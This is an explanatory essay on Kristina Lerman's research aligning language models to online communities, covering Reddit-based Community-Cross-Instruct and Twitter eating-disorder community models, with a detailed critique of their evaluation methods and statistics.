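# Kristina Lerman's work on aligning language models to online communities

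## What it means to align a language model to an online community

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write and answer questions. Kristina Lerman and her colleagues train such models further on the posts of a single online community, such as a Reddit forum or a cluster of Twitter users who share one another's posts. They want the model to answer as the members would, so that researchers can question it instead of them, but it is hard to know how far to trust its answers.

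Lerman trained as a physicist and studies how social media platforms shape behaviour. She spent 27 years at the University of Southern California (USC) and now works at Indiana University, according to the Luddy School's page *Kristina Lerman*. She did the research on community models while at USC's Information Sciences Institute, where her co-authors on the two central papers, Zihao He, Minh Duc Chu, Rebecca Dorn and Siyi Guo, also worked. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped fund both papers, and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research helped fund one. The institute also lists the Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation among her funders.

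The researchers align models to communities because they are dissatisfied with surveys. He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Cross-Instruct*, the paper on Reddit forums, point out that surveys are slow and expensive, that some people never respond, and that those who do may change their answers to look respectable. Stigma makes these problems worse. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, study Twitter communities around dieting and eating disorders, where they consider screening individual users with a questionnaire impractical and possibly unethical. Yet these users post openly about their bodies and their eating. Both papers therefore propose a "digital twin", a model that learns from a community's posts and answers the questionnaire in its place. Posts share some of the problems of surveys, because people choose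 whether to post and they post for an audience.

### Three ways to question a model

Suppose a researcher wants to know what the members of r/RideToWork, an invented forum for bicycle commuters, think about requiring cyclists by law to wear helmets.

The method that takes the least work is prompting by name. The researcher writes "Answer as a member of r/RideToWork would" in front of the question and shows the model no posts. The model then relies on what it learned about the forum, or about cyclists in general, during its original training, which may be outdated or stereotyped. The method also requires a group with a name, such as a Reddit forum. A cluster of people who retweet one another has no name and, as He and colleagues note, can't always be described briefly.

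With in-context examples, the researcher pastes a few hundred real comments from the forum into the prompt and then asks about helmets. The comments give the model some evidence to use, but they don't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The researcher therefore has to include the same comments again with the next question.

Finetuning changes the model's weights. The researcher trains the model further on a smaller dataset from the forum, then asks the helmet question without attaching any comments. In Lerman's group, that dataset consists of instruction-response pairs, each containing a question or task and the answer the model should learn to give. For the cyclists, one pair might be "How should a city spend its road budget?" and "Protected lanes first, then the potholes." The pairs don't have to mention helmets, because the researcher hopes that after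 enough of them the forum's outlook will carry over to new questions.

The meaning of "steering" varies between papers. He and colleagues use it for naming the community in the prompt, while *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, uses it for in-context examples and finetuning.

### Alignment as agreement with a group

In most writing on AI, alignment means getting a system to act on human intentions and values, including safety. Following Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, He and colleagues use the word only for agreement between a model's views and those of people. A model is then always aligned with particular people, so one that matches Democrats on abortion cannot also match Republicans. Closer alignment is not always good. One of the communities that Chu and colleagues model promotes eating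 disorders, and they expected a well-aligned model to reproduce its harmful talk.

Santurkar and colleagues had real poll answers, which are hard to get for an online forum. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans, and they also had the responses of 60 demographic groups. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they could read off the probability of each answer letter instead of asking for one answer. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one and treated the result as the model's spread of opinion.

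Then they measured how far the model's distribution of answers was from a group's. On most questions the options run in order, from "a great deal" to "not at all", so they counted the distance in steps between options. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average number of steps the model's answers must move to match the group's. For a question with N options, the alignment score is 1 − W/(N − 1), and the overall score is the average across questions. If every respondent picks the first of four options, a model scores about 0.67 if it puts all its probability on the second option and 0 if it puts it all on the fourth.

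Each of the 60 groups resembled the American public as a whole more closely than any model did. On most topics, the gap between a model and the public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Prompting a model with a group's identity helped only modestly, even though Santurkar and colleagues used the best of three ways to supply it for each question. One of the newer models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, so it oversimplified the views of the groups it most resembled.

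### From partisan tweets to community models

Training a model on a community's own words predates Lerman's papers. In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues at MIT identified committed partisans on Twitter by the politicians they followed. They then finetuned one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.7 million Democratic tweets and another on 4.7 million Republican ones. To find out what each side thought of Joe Biden, they had each model write 1,000 endings to the phrase "Joe Biden is the" and used a separate program to score each ending as negative, neutral or positive. They took the average score as the community's stance. They then checked whether the models correctly predicted which party felt warmer towards each of 30 public figures and social groups, using the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey in which 3,080 adults rated them from 0 to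 100.

The best version got 97% right. A much simpler method, averaging the sentiment of real tweets that mention each target, got 93%, so the language model gained only about one target in 30. And 65 to 70% of the tweets that the finetuned models generated already appeared in their training data, so the models were largely repeating what members had posted. That does little harm when the question is about Joe Biden, but it is weak evidence that a model could represent a community's views on something its members had never discussed. Jiang and colleagues describe the model as "no substitute for deeper engagement with a community".

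Sorting Twitter users into two parties is also crude. In *Reading Between the Tweets*, He, Rao and colleagues (2024) extended the method to communities that nobody had defined in advance. From 41 million tweets about the 2020 US election, they built a network linking users to the news outlets they shared, then used an algorithm to split it into clusters of users who shared similar news. They kept the 20 largest clusters, in which the proportion of liberal tweets ranged from 5% to 96%, and finetuned a copy of GPT-2 on each. During training, they also mixed in tweets from other communities, in proportion to how often the community being modeled retweeted them.

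Nobody had surveyed these 20 communities, so the researchers built a substitute from the ANES ratings by averaging liberals' and conservatives' answers, weighted by each community's share of liberal and conservative tweets. The models' ranking of the communities by warmth towards a given target correlated with the substitute's ranking at 0.47 to 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. Without the mixed-in tweets, the correlation was 0.40 to 0.45. Mixing in tweets at random, without regard to who retweeted whom, produced roughly half of the improvement or more.

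For any one target, the substitute measure ranks the communities by their share of liberal tweets, in either ascending or descending order. A model could therefore do well by picking up only a community's party mix. Ranking the 30 targets within a single community requires more, and the correlations for that ranking were only 0.07 to 0.16.

Both projects used unfinished phrases as prompts because GPT-2 had learned only to continue text. Given the helmet question and four lettered options, a GPT-2 trained on millions of tweets will probably produce more tweet text, such as a joke, a complaint or another question, because nothing in its training rewarded choosing a letter. Comparing the probabilities of the letters, as Santurkar and colleagues did, would give a choice of sorts, but both teams relied on sentiment instead. Newer models also undergo instruction tuning, in which they learn from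 many examples to do what a prompt asks. When He and colleagues told GPT-2 and GPT-3 without this tuning to answer as an independent who agrees with each party a stated percentage of the time, the answers bore almost no relation to the percentages.

Instruction tuning alone does not solve the problem either. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, either with no identity in the prompt or as a liberal or a conservative. They wanted to measure tone, which a survey misses, since two people can both support mask mandates, one with pride and the other with grief. Classifiers scored the emotions and moral sentiments in the models' tweets and in real ones. The paper defines alignment as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

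Nearly every model was less similar to both political camps than the camps were to each other. Naming the camp in the prompt made almost no difference to models without instruction tuning. It brought 8 of the 12 instruction-tuned models closer to the target group on COVID-19, but nearly all of them were still less similar to that group than the two camps were to each other, and they stayed closer to liberals even when the prompt asked for a conservative. The classifiers were imperfect and much smaller than most of the models they evaluated, but they scored both human and machine tweets, so the comparison is probably still valid.

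These results largely explain the design of the two central papers. The model has to follow instructions to take a survey, and it needs finetuning on the community because naming the community in the prompt is not enough. The paper on Reddit forums uses another language model, GPT-4o, to write the training pairs, while the paper on Twitter communities uses real tweets as the responses.

### Where this sits in pluralistic alignment

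Researchers in a related area study how AI systems could serve people who disagree with each other. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call a system pluralistic if it can represent diverse human values and perspectives, and they define three forms of pluralism. They object that the usual training from human feedback fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

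An Overton pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. Asked whether cyclists should have to wear helmets, it would give the safety case for a law, the case for letting adults choose, and the concern that a law discourages cycling. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. Such a system can include models of single communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system that joins community-specific models to a base model and uses another model to merge their views into one response.

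A steerable model takes on a perspective that the user picks, such as the cyclists', and answers faithfully from it. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a perspective defined too broadly hides the differences among the people it is meant to represent. Faithfulness is also hard to verify from answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of organisational decisions, reports that in one domain, models were similarly accurate but differed widely in how well their decision process matched the organisation's.

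A distributional model reproduces the spread of views in a population. If three in ten members of r/RideToWork want a helmet law, about three in ten of the model's answers should favour one. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that ordinary alignment training makes models worse at this. In every comparison they ran on questions from international opinion surveys, tuned models matched the answers of real populations less closely than their untuned versions did.

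Lerman's work comes closest to the steerable form, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies alignment to particular groups and cultures as steerable, but the fit is loose. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind one model that receives the perspective as an input, whereas Lerman's group finetunes a separate copy for each community. Lerman's group also wants to pilot surveys and simulate populations, which Sorensen and colleagues treat as uses of the distributional form. A poll that reported only that the cyclists oppose a helmet law would leave out the three in ten who want one. Yet when He and colleagues put a survey question to one of their Reddit models, they draw 20 answers and keep the most common. They concede that a single answer per question cannot capture the range of opinion inside a community.

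## How Community-Cross-Instruct trains models on Reddit and tests them with generated surveys

Community-Cross-Instruct turns forum comments into question-and-answer pairs for training. Earlier methods for generating such pairs usually started from example questions written by experts, so each new subject required new experts. Community-Cross-Instruct instead uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which reads comments from several forums at once, then writes the questions and an answer on behalf of each forum. Some of these questions become training data and the rest become the test.

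### From comments to questions

The researchers collected Reddit posts and comments from 2019 to 2022, using five subreddits (Reddit forums) for politics and three for diet. The political subreddits were r/Liberal, r/Conservative, r/NeutralPolitics, r/Anarcho_Capitalism (whose members want free markets without a state), and r/AskThe_Donald (where users ask supporters of Donald Trump questions).

Community-Cross-Instruct first sorts the texts of a domain by topic with the program BERTopic. BERTopic converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds dense clusters and labels each with its most characteristic words. One political cluster has the keywords "ballots, fraud, election, voter". The texts are sorted first because the next step compares forums, which is only useful if they are discussing the same topic.

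For each topic, the researchers take a chunk of 50 comments from each forum and combine the chunks in one prompt, so a full political prompt contains 250 comments. They ask GPT-4o to write three open questions and two multiple-choice questions with four options, and to answer each question for every forum. Open answers must be shorter than 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They tell GPT-4o to answer as members would, echo the comments, and not use what it already knows about the forums. They also ask for detailed questions that "trigger different responses that differentiate between different subreddits". They then repeat the process with new comments and other topics.

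In the paper's example, an open question about marijuana comes with a short answer for each forum, and a multiple-choice question comes with the letter of each forum's answer. The r/Liberal and r/Conservative models each train on the open question with their own forum's answer. The researchers use the multiple-choice questions only for testing, where a model has to choose between four options using what it learned from written opinions.

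The paper by He and colleagues appeared in November 2024 at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology. An earlier version used different forums, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4o. It includes a training example on vaccine mandates. Claude's answer for r/Conservative is that mandates are government overreach, and its answer for r/democrats is that some may be needed but hesitant people have valid reasons. These are one-line position statements in clean prose. A model trained on them learns GPT-4o's or Claude's description of a forum's beliefs, and very little about how the forum's members write.

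### Training and testing

Community-Cross-Instruct finetunes two models on the open questions: Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with public weights, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that outsiders can finetune through a paid service.

The datasets are small. GPT-4o wrote 156 to 202 multiple-choice questions for each political forum. It wrote three open questions for every two multiple-choice ones, which implies roughly 230 to 300 open questions per forum before the researchers set any aside. The researchers report costs of $2 and $5. In the earlier version, which had several thousand training questions per domain, finetuning took about 10 minutes for Llama on four high-end graphics processors and about 40 minutes for GPT-3.5. A social scientist could repeat this on a very modest budget, which is an advantage over running a survey.

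The researchers hold questions back for the test in two ways. They either set aside a random 15%, so the model has trained on other questions about the same topics, or hold back whole topics. Holding back whole topics is closer to how anyone would use such a model, since a survey will usually raise subjects that the training data didn't cover.

A model's most common answer out of 20 counts as correct if it matches the reference answer, the letter that GPT-4o assigned to the forum. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and random guessing would give 25%.

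### What finetuning added

He and colleagues compare four ways of getting a model to answer as a forum would: putting 300 of the forum's comments in the prompt as examples, naming the forum in the prompt, finetuning the model, and combining finetuning with naming the forum.

The widest gap is between finetuning and in-context examples. In politics, the finetuned Llama models averaged 60.2%, while Llama with 300 comments in its prompt averaged 21.7%, which is worse than guessing. Many of the replies were irrelevant to the question, so the score doesn't measure how much the model had learned about the forum from the comments. The comparison is good evidence that putting hundreds of comments before a question is a bad way to survey a small model, but weak evidence that the finetuned models knew 38 points more about the forum.

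Prompting by name is the more useful baseline because the model does answer the question when given the name. Finetuning alone scored between 1.6 points lower and 7.6 points higher than prompting by name, depending on which average is used. Combining the two raised every average over prompting by name alone, by 0.8 to 9.3 points, on both shared and unseen topics. So the name already provides most of the performance, at least for forums well known enough for the model to have learned about them in its original training. The case for finetuning is stronger for communities without a name, but the Reddit experiment doesn't test any.

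The earlier version gives some idea of why the gain varies. Without finetuning or a forum's name in the prompt, both models matched r/Conservative and r/Republican less well than the other political forums. Naming the forum helped a good deal and finetuning helped further, though results for these two forums still trailed the rest. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from finetuning on r/Anarchism, perhaps because it could already reproduce the anarchist position. Naming the forum made both models worse on r/Fitness and r/xxfitness, a fitness forum for women and non-binary people. He and colleagues suspect that these forums hold too wide a range of opinion for a model to imitate from a name alone. On r/GettingShredded, which had the least data, GPT-3.5 did better with the name than with finetuning. These explanations are guesses after the fact, but they fit the idea that finetuning helps most where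 the model starts with wrong or limited information about a forum.

### How much could be chance

The test sets are small enough for sampling error to matter a lot. The estimates that follow are not in the paper. They use the standard error of a proportion, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting beside every score of this kind:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). Fifteen percent of the 156 to 202 questions per political forum is about 23 to 30 questions, so at an accuracy of 60%, the standard error for one forum is 9 to 10 points. The scores on unseen topics seem to rest on about 36 to 46 questions each, which gives a standard error of 7 to 8 points at the same accuracy.

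Even this is a little optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the usual error bars, built from this formula, are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, which works better on small samples. For a model that gets 16 of 27 questions right, or 59%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 41% to 76%. The ranking of the forums' models is therefore weak evidence of real differences between them.

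Averages are more precise than single scores. If the five political scores were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 4 points. They aren't quite independent, because GPT-4o wrote each question for several forums at once, and Miller shows that ignoring such grouping can make a result look much more precise than it is. Testing two methods on the same questions makes the comparison between them more precise, because both tend to miss the hard ones. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their five-forum averages also has a standard error of roughly 4 points.

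By that estimate, a gain of 8 or 9 points is around two standard errors, and a gain of 0.8 or a loss of 1.6 could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that adding finetuning to the forum's name helped in every average. These averages aren't independent, because they share questions and training data, but a method that did nothing would probably have produced a few losses. Finetuning likely raises agreement with the reference answers by a few points. A larger test could have settled this, and the earlier version had one, since 15% of its 4,457 political questions would be about 670.

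### Whether the reference answers are right

All of this measures agreement with GPT-4o's reading of a forum. He and colleagues tried to get answers from members by posting their questions to the subreddits, but moderators removed the posts immediately and some forums banned the researchers' accounts. The researchers take this as a sign of how hard such communities are to survey directly. It shows that posting a questionnaire in a forum can fail completely, but it's weaker evidence that members can't be reached, since a researcher might still find them through a paid survey panel or with a moderator's help.

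As a substitute, the researchers had annotators read the forums and answer a sample of the questions as members would. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 55% to 75% of 20 political questions, depending on the forum, and on 50% to 70% of 10 diet questions. The researchers did not run this check for r/NeutralPolitics.

The paper calls this strong agreement, which seems too generous. It's clearly better than the 25% expected by chance, at least in politics. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If all four letters are equally common, 55% to 75% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.40 to 0.67, and 50% to 70% becomes 0.33 to 0.60. "Moderate" would be a better word for most of that range. The samples are also tiny. The weakest diet forum had five matches out of ten, which gives a Wilson interval of 24% to 76%, so guessing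 can't be ruled out there.

Percentages like these are also hard to judge without knowing how often two people would agree with each other. GPT-4o's 65% would be nearly as good as a second reader if two careful readers of r/Liberal gave the same answer 70% of the time, but poor if they agreed 95% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* by leaving out one human annotator at a time and checking whether the model matches the remaining annotators as well as that person did. They recommend having at least three annotators and 50 to 100 examples before replacing human labels with a model's.

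In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extend the method to datasets in which different people labelled different items, and report that about 100 items are often enough. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With each model's best prompt, models qualified to stand in for a human annotator in 47% of cases, and the result depended mainly on the task. A model's success on other labelling tasks is therefore little reason to trust it on the views of r/AskThe_Donald.

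The earlier version shows how fragile a check on 20 questions is. Each forum had one annotator. The annotator for r/Libertarian agreed with Claude on 45% of the questions, and He and colleagues left that forum out of their results, explaining that libertarian principles lead to answers that depend heavily on context. They kept r/xxfitness, where the annotator agreed with Claude on 50%, just one more question than for r/Libertarian.

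Disagreement between annotators and GPT-4o also limits what a high score can mean. The annotators would have scored only 55% to 75% on the political questions they checked, and the finetuned Llama models averaged 60.2% on the political test. This could mean that the models do about as well as a person who has read the forum, or that the models and the annotators matched GPT-4o's answers on different questions, with the models repeating GPT-4o's mistakes. The published percentages don't distinguish between these possibilities.

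Some of the questions are flawed. In the sample that He and colleagues print, one diet question is about a realistic rate of weight loss per week, with the options 5 pounds, 0.5 to 2 pounds, 3 to 4 pounds and 4 to 6 pounds. It can be answered correctly from ordinary health advice, without any knowledge of the forum. A political question begins "According to the comments", although the prompt forbade the word "comment" and ruled out reading-test questions. Another is about whether members see the term "echo chamber" as a necessary evil, something to avoid, a positive thing or a misunderstood concept, and it's hard to see how 50 comments would settle that. Easy questions raise every method's score and ambiguous ones add noise, so both make real differences between methods harder to detect.

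### One model writes the training data and the test

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the answers used to score the models. Suppose it relies on a stereotype of r/Conservative and makes the forum sound harsher on marijuana than its members are. The finetuned model would learn that exaggeration, and the test would reward it for repeating it. Its score would rise even as it represented the real forum less accurately. The instruction not to use background knowledge is meant to prevent this, but the method doesn't check whether GPT-4o followed it. He and colleagues concede that using one model for both jobs may inflate the scores.

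Research on other tasks suggests that they are right to worry. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on tests the models had written with their scores on tests written by people. A model scored higher relative to other models on its own test, by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Wrong labels explained most of this advantage (67% and 80% respectively), because a model that mislabels a question tends to make the same mistake when it answers. Although a finetuned Llama is a different model from GPT-4o, it has trained on GPT-4o's answers and could inherit its mistakes.

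Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a setup closer to this one. They finetuned small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each clearly favoured the models trained on their own answers, but the effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges compared free text, so they could reward a familiar style, which can't happen when a test only compares answer letters. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found that each of three models ranked its own translations first when it wrote and scored the test, even with a prompt that called for varied material.

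None of these experiments involved opinion surveys, so they show the likely direction of the error in the Reddit results but not its size. The bias helps a finetuned model more than one given only the forum's name, because the finetuned model was trained on hundreds of GPT-4o's answers for that forum and the other on none. Finetuning beats giving the name by at most 9.3 points, and a bias of a few points would account for a good part of that.

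Testing on unseen topics partly solves the problem, because a model that never trained on marijuana can't have memorised GPT-4o's mistakes about it. But if the caricature is general, such as conservatives always choosing the most hostile option, it will carry over to new topics just as a real outlook would.

The obvious remedy is to have one model write the training data and another write the test. In the earlier version, He and colleagues said they had tried this, but neither GPT-4 nor Gemini wrote questions as good as Claude 3's. The final version used GPT-4o for the same work, which suggests that two capable models had become available. The researchers list more varied models, human review and outside evaluation as future work.

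### Questions chosen to divide

He and colleagues also measured how often the forums agree with each other. Between r/Liberal and r/Conservative, Cohen's kappa was 0.01. If the four answer letters are equally common, the two forums gave the same answer on about 26% of questions, compared with 25% expected by chance.

GPT-4o was instructed to write questions that separate the forums, so it was less likely to include questions that everyone would answer alike. The kappa therefore partly measures how well GPT-4o followed the prompt, and it does not show that liberals and conservatives on Reddit agree about nothing. To estimate how much two communities disagree, a researcher would have to choose questions without regard to how the communities would answer them, as a polling organisation does.

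Questions that divide the forums are useful for testing the models. If the reference answers for r/Liberal and r/Conservative rarely coincide, a model that gives the same sensible answers for both forums can't score well on both. But a model can do well on such a test by exaggerating, because it isn't penalised for inventing disagreement on the many subjects where the forums' members think alike.

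He and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They describe the method for generating training pairs as their main contribution and the generated survey as a secondary one, and they don't claim that the survey is the best way to measure alignment. That's a fair defence of the training method, which someone could evaluate in another way. But it does little to support the claim that the finetuned models accurately represent their communities, because the main evidence for that claim is agreement with the generated survey.

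A later paper, *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues, 2026), avoided GPT-4o's double role by finetuning a small model on members' own replies in 112 subreddits about urban well-being and comparing its output with real text. The researchers tried five ways of grouping users. When they grouped users by subreddit, a classifier could identify the intended community from the generated replies 2.6 times as well as chance, the best result of the five, but this grouping also produced the text least like real Reddit comments.

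## Comparing generated tweets with real ones and giving the models an eating disorder screener

In the second central paper, Chu and colleagues finetune models on a community's tweets, then compare the tweets the models generate with real ones. They also give the models a questionnaire that screens people for eating disorders, the only time either paper uses a questionnaire written for humans.

### Training on members' own words

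The researchers collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders, posted by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. They linked users who retweeted each other and used an algorithm to find clusters with many internal links and few external ones. GPT-4 summarised a sample of posts from each of the 20 largest clusters. The researchers used these summaries to merge 17 clusters into six communities: pro-eating-disorder, anti-eating-disorder, keto (a very low-carbohydrate diet) and diet, body image, healthy lifestyle and weight loss, and weight loss drugs. The anti-eating-disorder community mostly attacks the pro-eating-disorder one, often angrily.

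For each community, the researchers kept up to 10,000 original tweets, choosing those most predictable to BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets. The body image community had only 3,300 tweets and the anti-eating-disorder community had 2,900. Filtering by predictability removes garbled text, but it probably also removes some of the slang and odd spelling that set a community apart.

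Each tweet became the response in an instruction-response pair, with an instruction drawn at random from 20 prompts such as "What would you tweet?" The researchers added 52,000 general pairs from the public Alpaca dataset so that the models could still follow other instructions. They finetuned a copy of Llama-3 for each community, which took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors. Tweets made up at most 16% of any community's training pairs, and about 5% of the anti-eating-disorder community's.

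The answers GPT-4o wrote for the Reddit models could misstate what members said and lose their tone, slang and hostility. Real tweets avoid both problems because they are the members' own words, but they aren't answers to specific questions. Any tweet fits the prompt "What would you tweet?", so the model learns what members talk about and how they talk. It has to extrapolate from that to answer a question the members were never asked.

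### Keeping the models from copying

A model that repeated its training tweets would do well in any comparison with real ones. This is a serious concern because most of the tweets generated by the earlier CommunityLM models appeared in their training data. Chu and colleagues therefore had each model generate 1,000 tweets on each of 27 topics related to eating disorders. The training tweets rarely name these topics, partly because the researchers had removed hashtags. No community had more than 33 training tweets containing any of the topic words.

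They also deleted duplicates, incoherent tweets and any generated tweet that scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-L when compared with a real one. ROUGE-L measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. They then sampled 6,000 generated tweets per community.

These steps rule out wholesale copying, but a generated ten-word tweet could share seven words, in the same order, with a real ten-word tweet and still pass. The topics are also less new to the models than the word counts suggest, because a community can discuss thinness without using any of the 27 labels.

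### How close the generated tweets came

The baseline is Llama-3 without finetuning, given 250 of the community's tweets as in-context examples and told to write like a member. The researchers cut each example off at 20 tokens, so the examples were often fragments. They didn't test prompting by name, which was the stronger baseline in the Reddit experiments.

For their first comparison, they trained a classifier, another copy of Llama-3, to tell which of the six communities a real tweet came from. It was right for 74% of real tweets it hadn't seen. On generated tweets, its F1 score, which balances missed tweets against false matches, was 0.53 for the finetuned models and 0.40 for the baseline. Guessing would give about 0.17. All the models wrote about the same 27 topics, so the classifier couldn't identify the keto community's tweets just by looking for keto. That makes 0.53 more impressive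 than it looks beside 74%, and it's the best evidence in the paper that the models learned something specific to each community.

The second comparison measures distance in meaning. BERTweet turns every tweet into a list of numbers, and the Fréchet distance compares the resulting cloud of points for generated tweets with the cloud for real ones:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two clouds, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices that describe their spread, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two clouds with the same centre and spread have a distance of zero.

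The finetuned models came closer to the real tweets for five of the six communities. For keto the distance fell from 1.19 to 0.50, and for the pro-eating-disorder community from 1.16 to 0.82. For weight loss drugs it rose from 0.90 to 1.99, which Chu and colleagues don't explain. One clue is that, by their count, none of this community's 10,000 training tweets mentions Ozempic or Wegovy, the drugs it is supposed to discuss. The only training example they print from it promotes diet pills. The filter for predictable tweets may have favoured advertising, though that alone wouldn't explain why finetuning did worse than in-context examples.

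It's also hard to say whether 0.50 is close. The paper doesn't give the distance between two random halves of a community's real tweets, which would show what a near-perfect score looks like, or the distance between two communities, which would show what a poor one looks like.

A classifier scored every tweet on eleven emotions, and the researchers compared the overall mix in generated and real tweets. They also compared the distribution of toxicity scores from a program that detects hostile language. The finetuned models matched the real tweets better than the baseline did in most communities on both measures. The most toxic tweets came from the anti-eating-disorder community, so a moderator who filtered by toxicity would remove that community's tweets first.

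Chu and colleagues therefore measured harm separately, defining it as promoting or glorifying unhealthy dieting and the objectification of bodies. Two annotators with expertise in eating disorders labelled 360 tweets, a third of them real, a third from the finetuned models and a third from the baseline. They agreed on a category of harm for only 41. The researchers conclude that the finetuned models reproduce a community's mix of harm better than the baseline does, but the evidence is weak, because 41 tweets divided among three sources and three categories leaves fewer than five per combination on average. Agreement was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.453 on whether a tweet was harmful and 0.617 on the type of harm, while the paper's limitations section gives a range of 0.384 to 0.519.

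The clearest result comes from a single expert who compared 300 pairs of tweets, each with one from a finetuned model and one from the baseline. The expert chose the finetuned model's tweet as the better match for the community in 248 pairs. Chance can't explain that margin, although one person's taste might explain some of it. The expert was asked to consider in-group language, community themes, capitalisation and coherence, most of which concern style. The result shows that finetuning beat a weak baseline, but not how convincing the tweets are, because the expert never had to tell a generated tweet from a real one.

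Finetuning also helped in later work on individual users, but unevenly. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) found that it greatly improved a small model's imitation of English replies on X (formerly Twitter) but barely helped with German ones. They advise researchers to validate such models in the setting where they'll use them.

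### Recognisable models and realistic ones

A classifier can recognise an exaggerated imitation of a community as easily as an accurate one, and perhaps more easily. *RedditPersona*, the later study of Reddit forums about urban well-being, gives some reason for concern about this. Ghaffari and colleagues sorted the same users into communities in five ways: by subreddit, by overlap in the subreddits they used, by similarity of what they wrote, by a blend of the previous two, and by who replied to whom. They trained one model for each way of sorting and told it in the prompt which community to write for.

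They then measured how well a classifier could identify the intended community, and used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the generated text as a whole resembled real comments. The sorting methods ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two measures. Sorting by subreddit gave the highest identification score (0.262) and the lowest MAUVE (0.079), while sorting by similarity of writing gave the lowest identification score (0.132) and the highest MAUVE (0.205).

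If the two measures were unrelated, the chance of the five ways of sorting lining up in exactly reverse order would be 1 in 120. But the five ways of sorting aren't independent, and the pattern doesn't hold for every measure of realism. The subreddit model, for instance, matched the sentiment of real comments best. Ghaffari and colleagues also had the models reply to posts from each community, so a classifier could rely on the subject of the post. Chu and colleagues prevented this by using the same topics for every community.

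In the Twitter study, finetuned models improved on untrained ones in recognisability and, for five communities, in closeness to real tweets. A trade-off between the two can still appear among finetuned models, so a high classifier score shouldn't count as evidence of fidelity unless a measure of realism supports it.

### The screener

Having found that the finetuned models beat the baseline, Chu and colleagues gave them questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, which the US National Eating Disorders Association offers online. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the researchers kept the most common answer. They then applied four criteria:

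- The first is a score from 0 to 100 on the Weight Concerns Scale. It averages five questions, about worry over weight compared with other people, fear of gaining three pounds, the most recent diet, the importance of weight, and feeling fat.
- The second is met if weight is more important than most other things in life, or the most important.
- The third is met if the fear of gaining three pounds is at least moderate.
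- The fourth is met by at least three "yes" answers about four ways of controlling weight.

| Community | Weight concerns | Importance of weight | Fear of gaining | Ways of controlling weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating-disorder | 45.0 | met | met | met |
| Keto and diet | 33.3 | met | met | met |
| Weight loss drugs | 16.7 | not met | not met | met |
| Body image | 15.0 | not met | not met | not met |
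| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 13.3 | met | not met | not met |
| Anti-eating-disorder | 13.3 | not met | not met | not met |

The order is roughly what a reader of the tweets would expect, which supports the method. The differences near the bottom are too small to be meaningful, since changing one answer by one option moves the score by at least 3.3 points.

The individual answers give less reason to trust the models. The pro-eating-disorder model's most common answer was that it worries a little less about weight than other people do. The keto model's most common answer was that it had never been on a diet, which is wrong for a digital twin of a dieting community. The models may have answered some questions more as general assistants than as community members, because a question with lettered options looks more like an ordinary instruction than like a request for a tweet.

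The table also contains mistakes. The anti-eating-disorder model chose "moderately afraid" of gaining three pounds, the same answer as the pro-eating-disorder model, so by the paper's definition it meets the third criterion. On the fourth criterion, the keto, body image and healthy lifestyle models gave identical answers, but only keto counts as meeting it. The answer to that question should be a number of times, but the models replied with letters, so it's unclear what their answers mean and the fourth column is best ignored.

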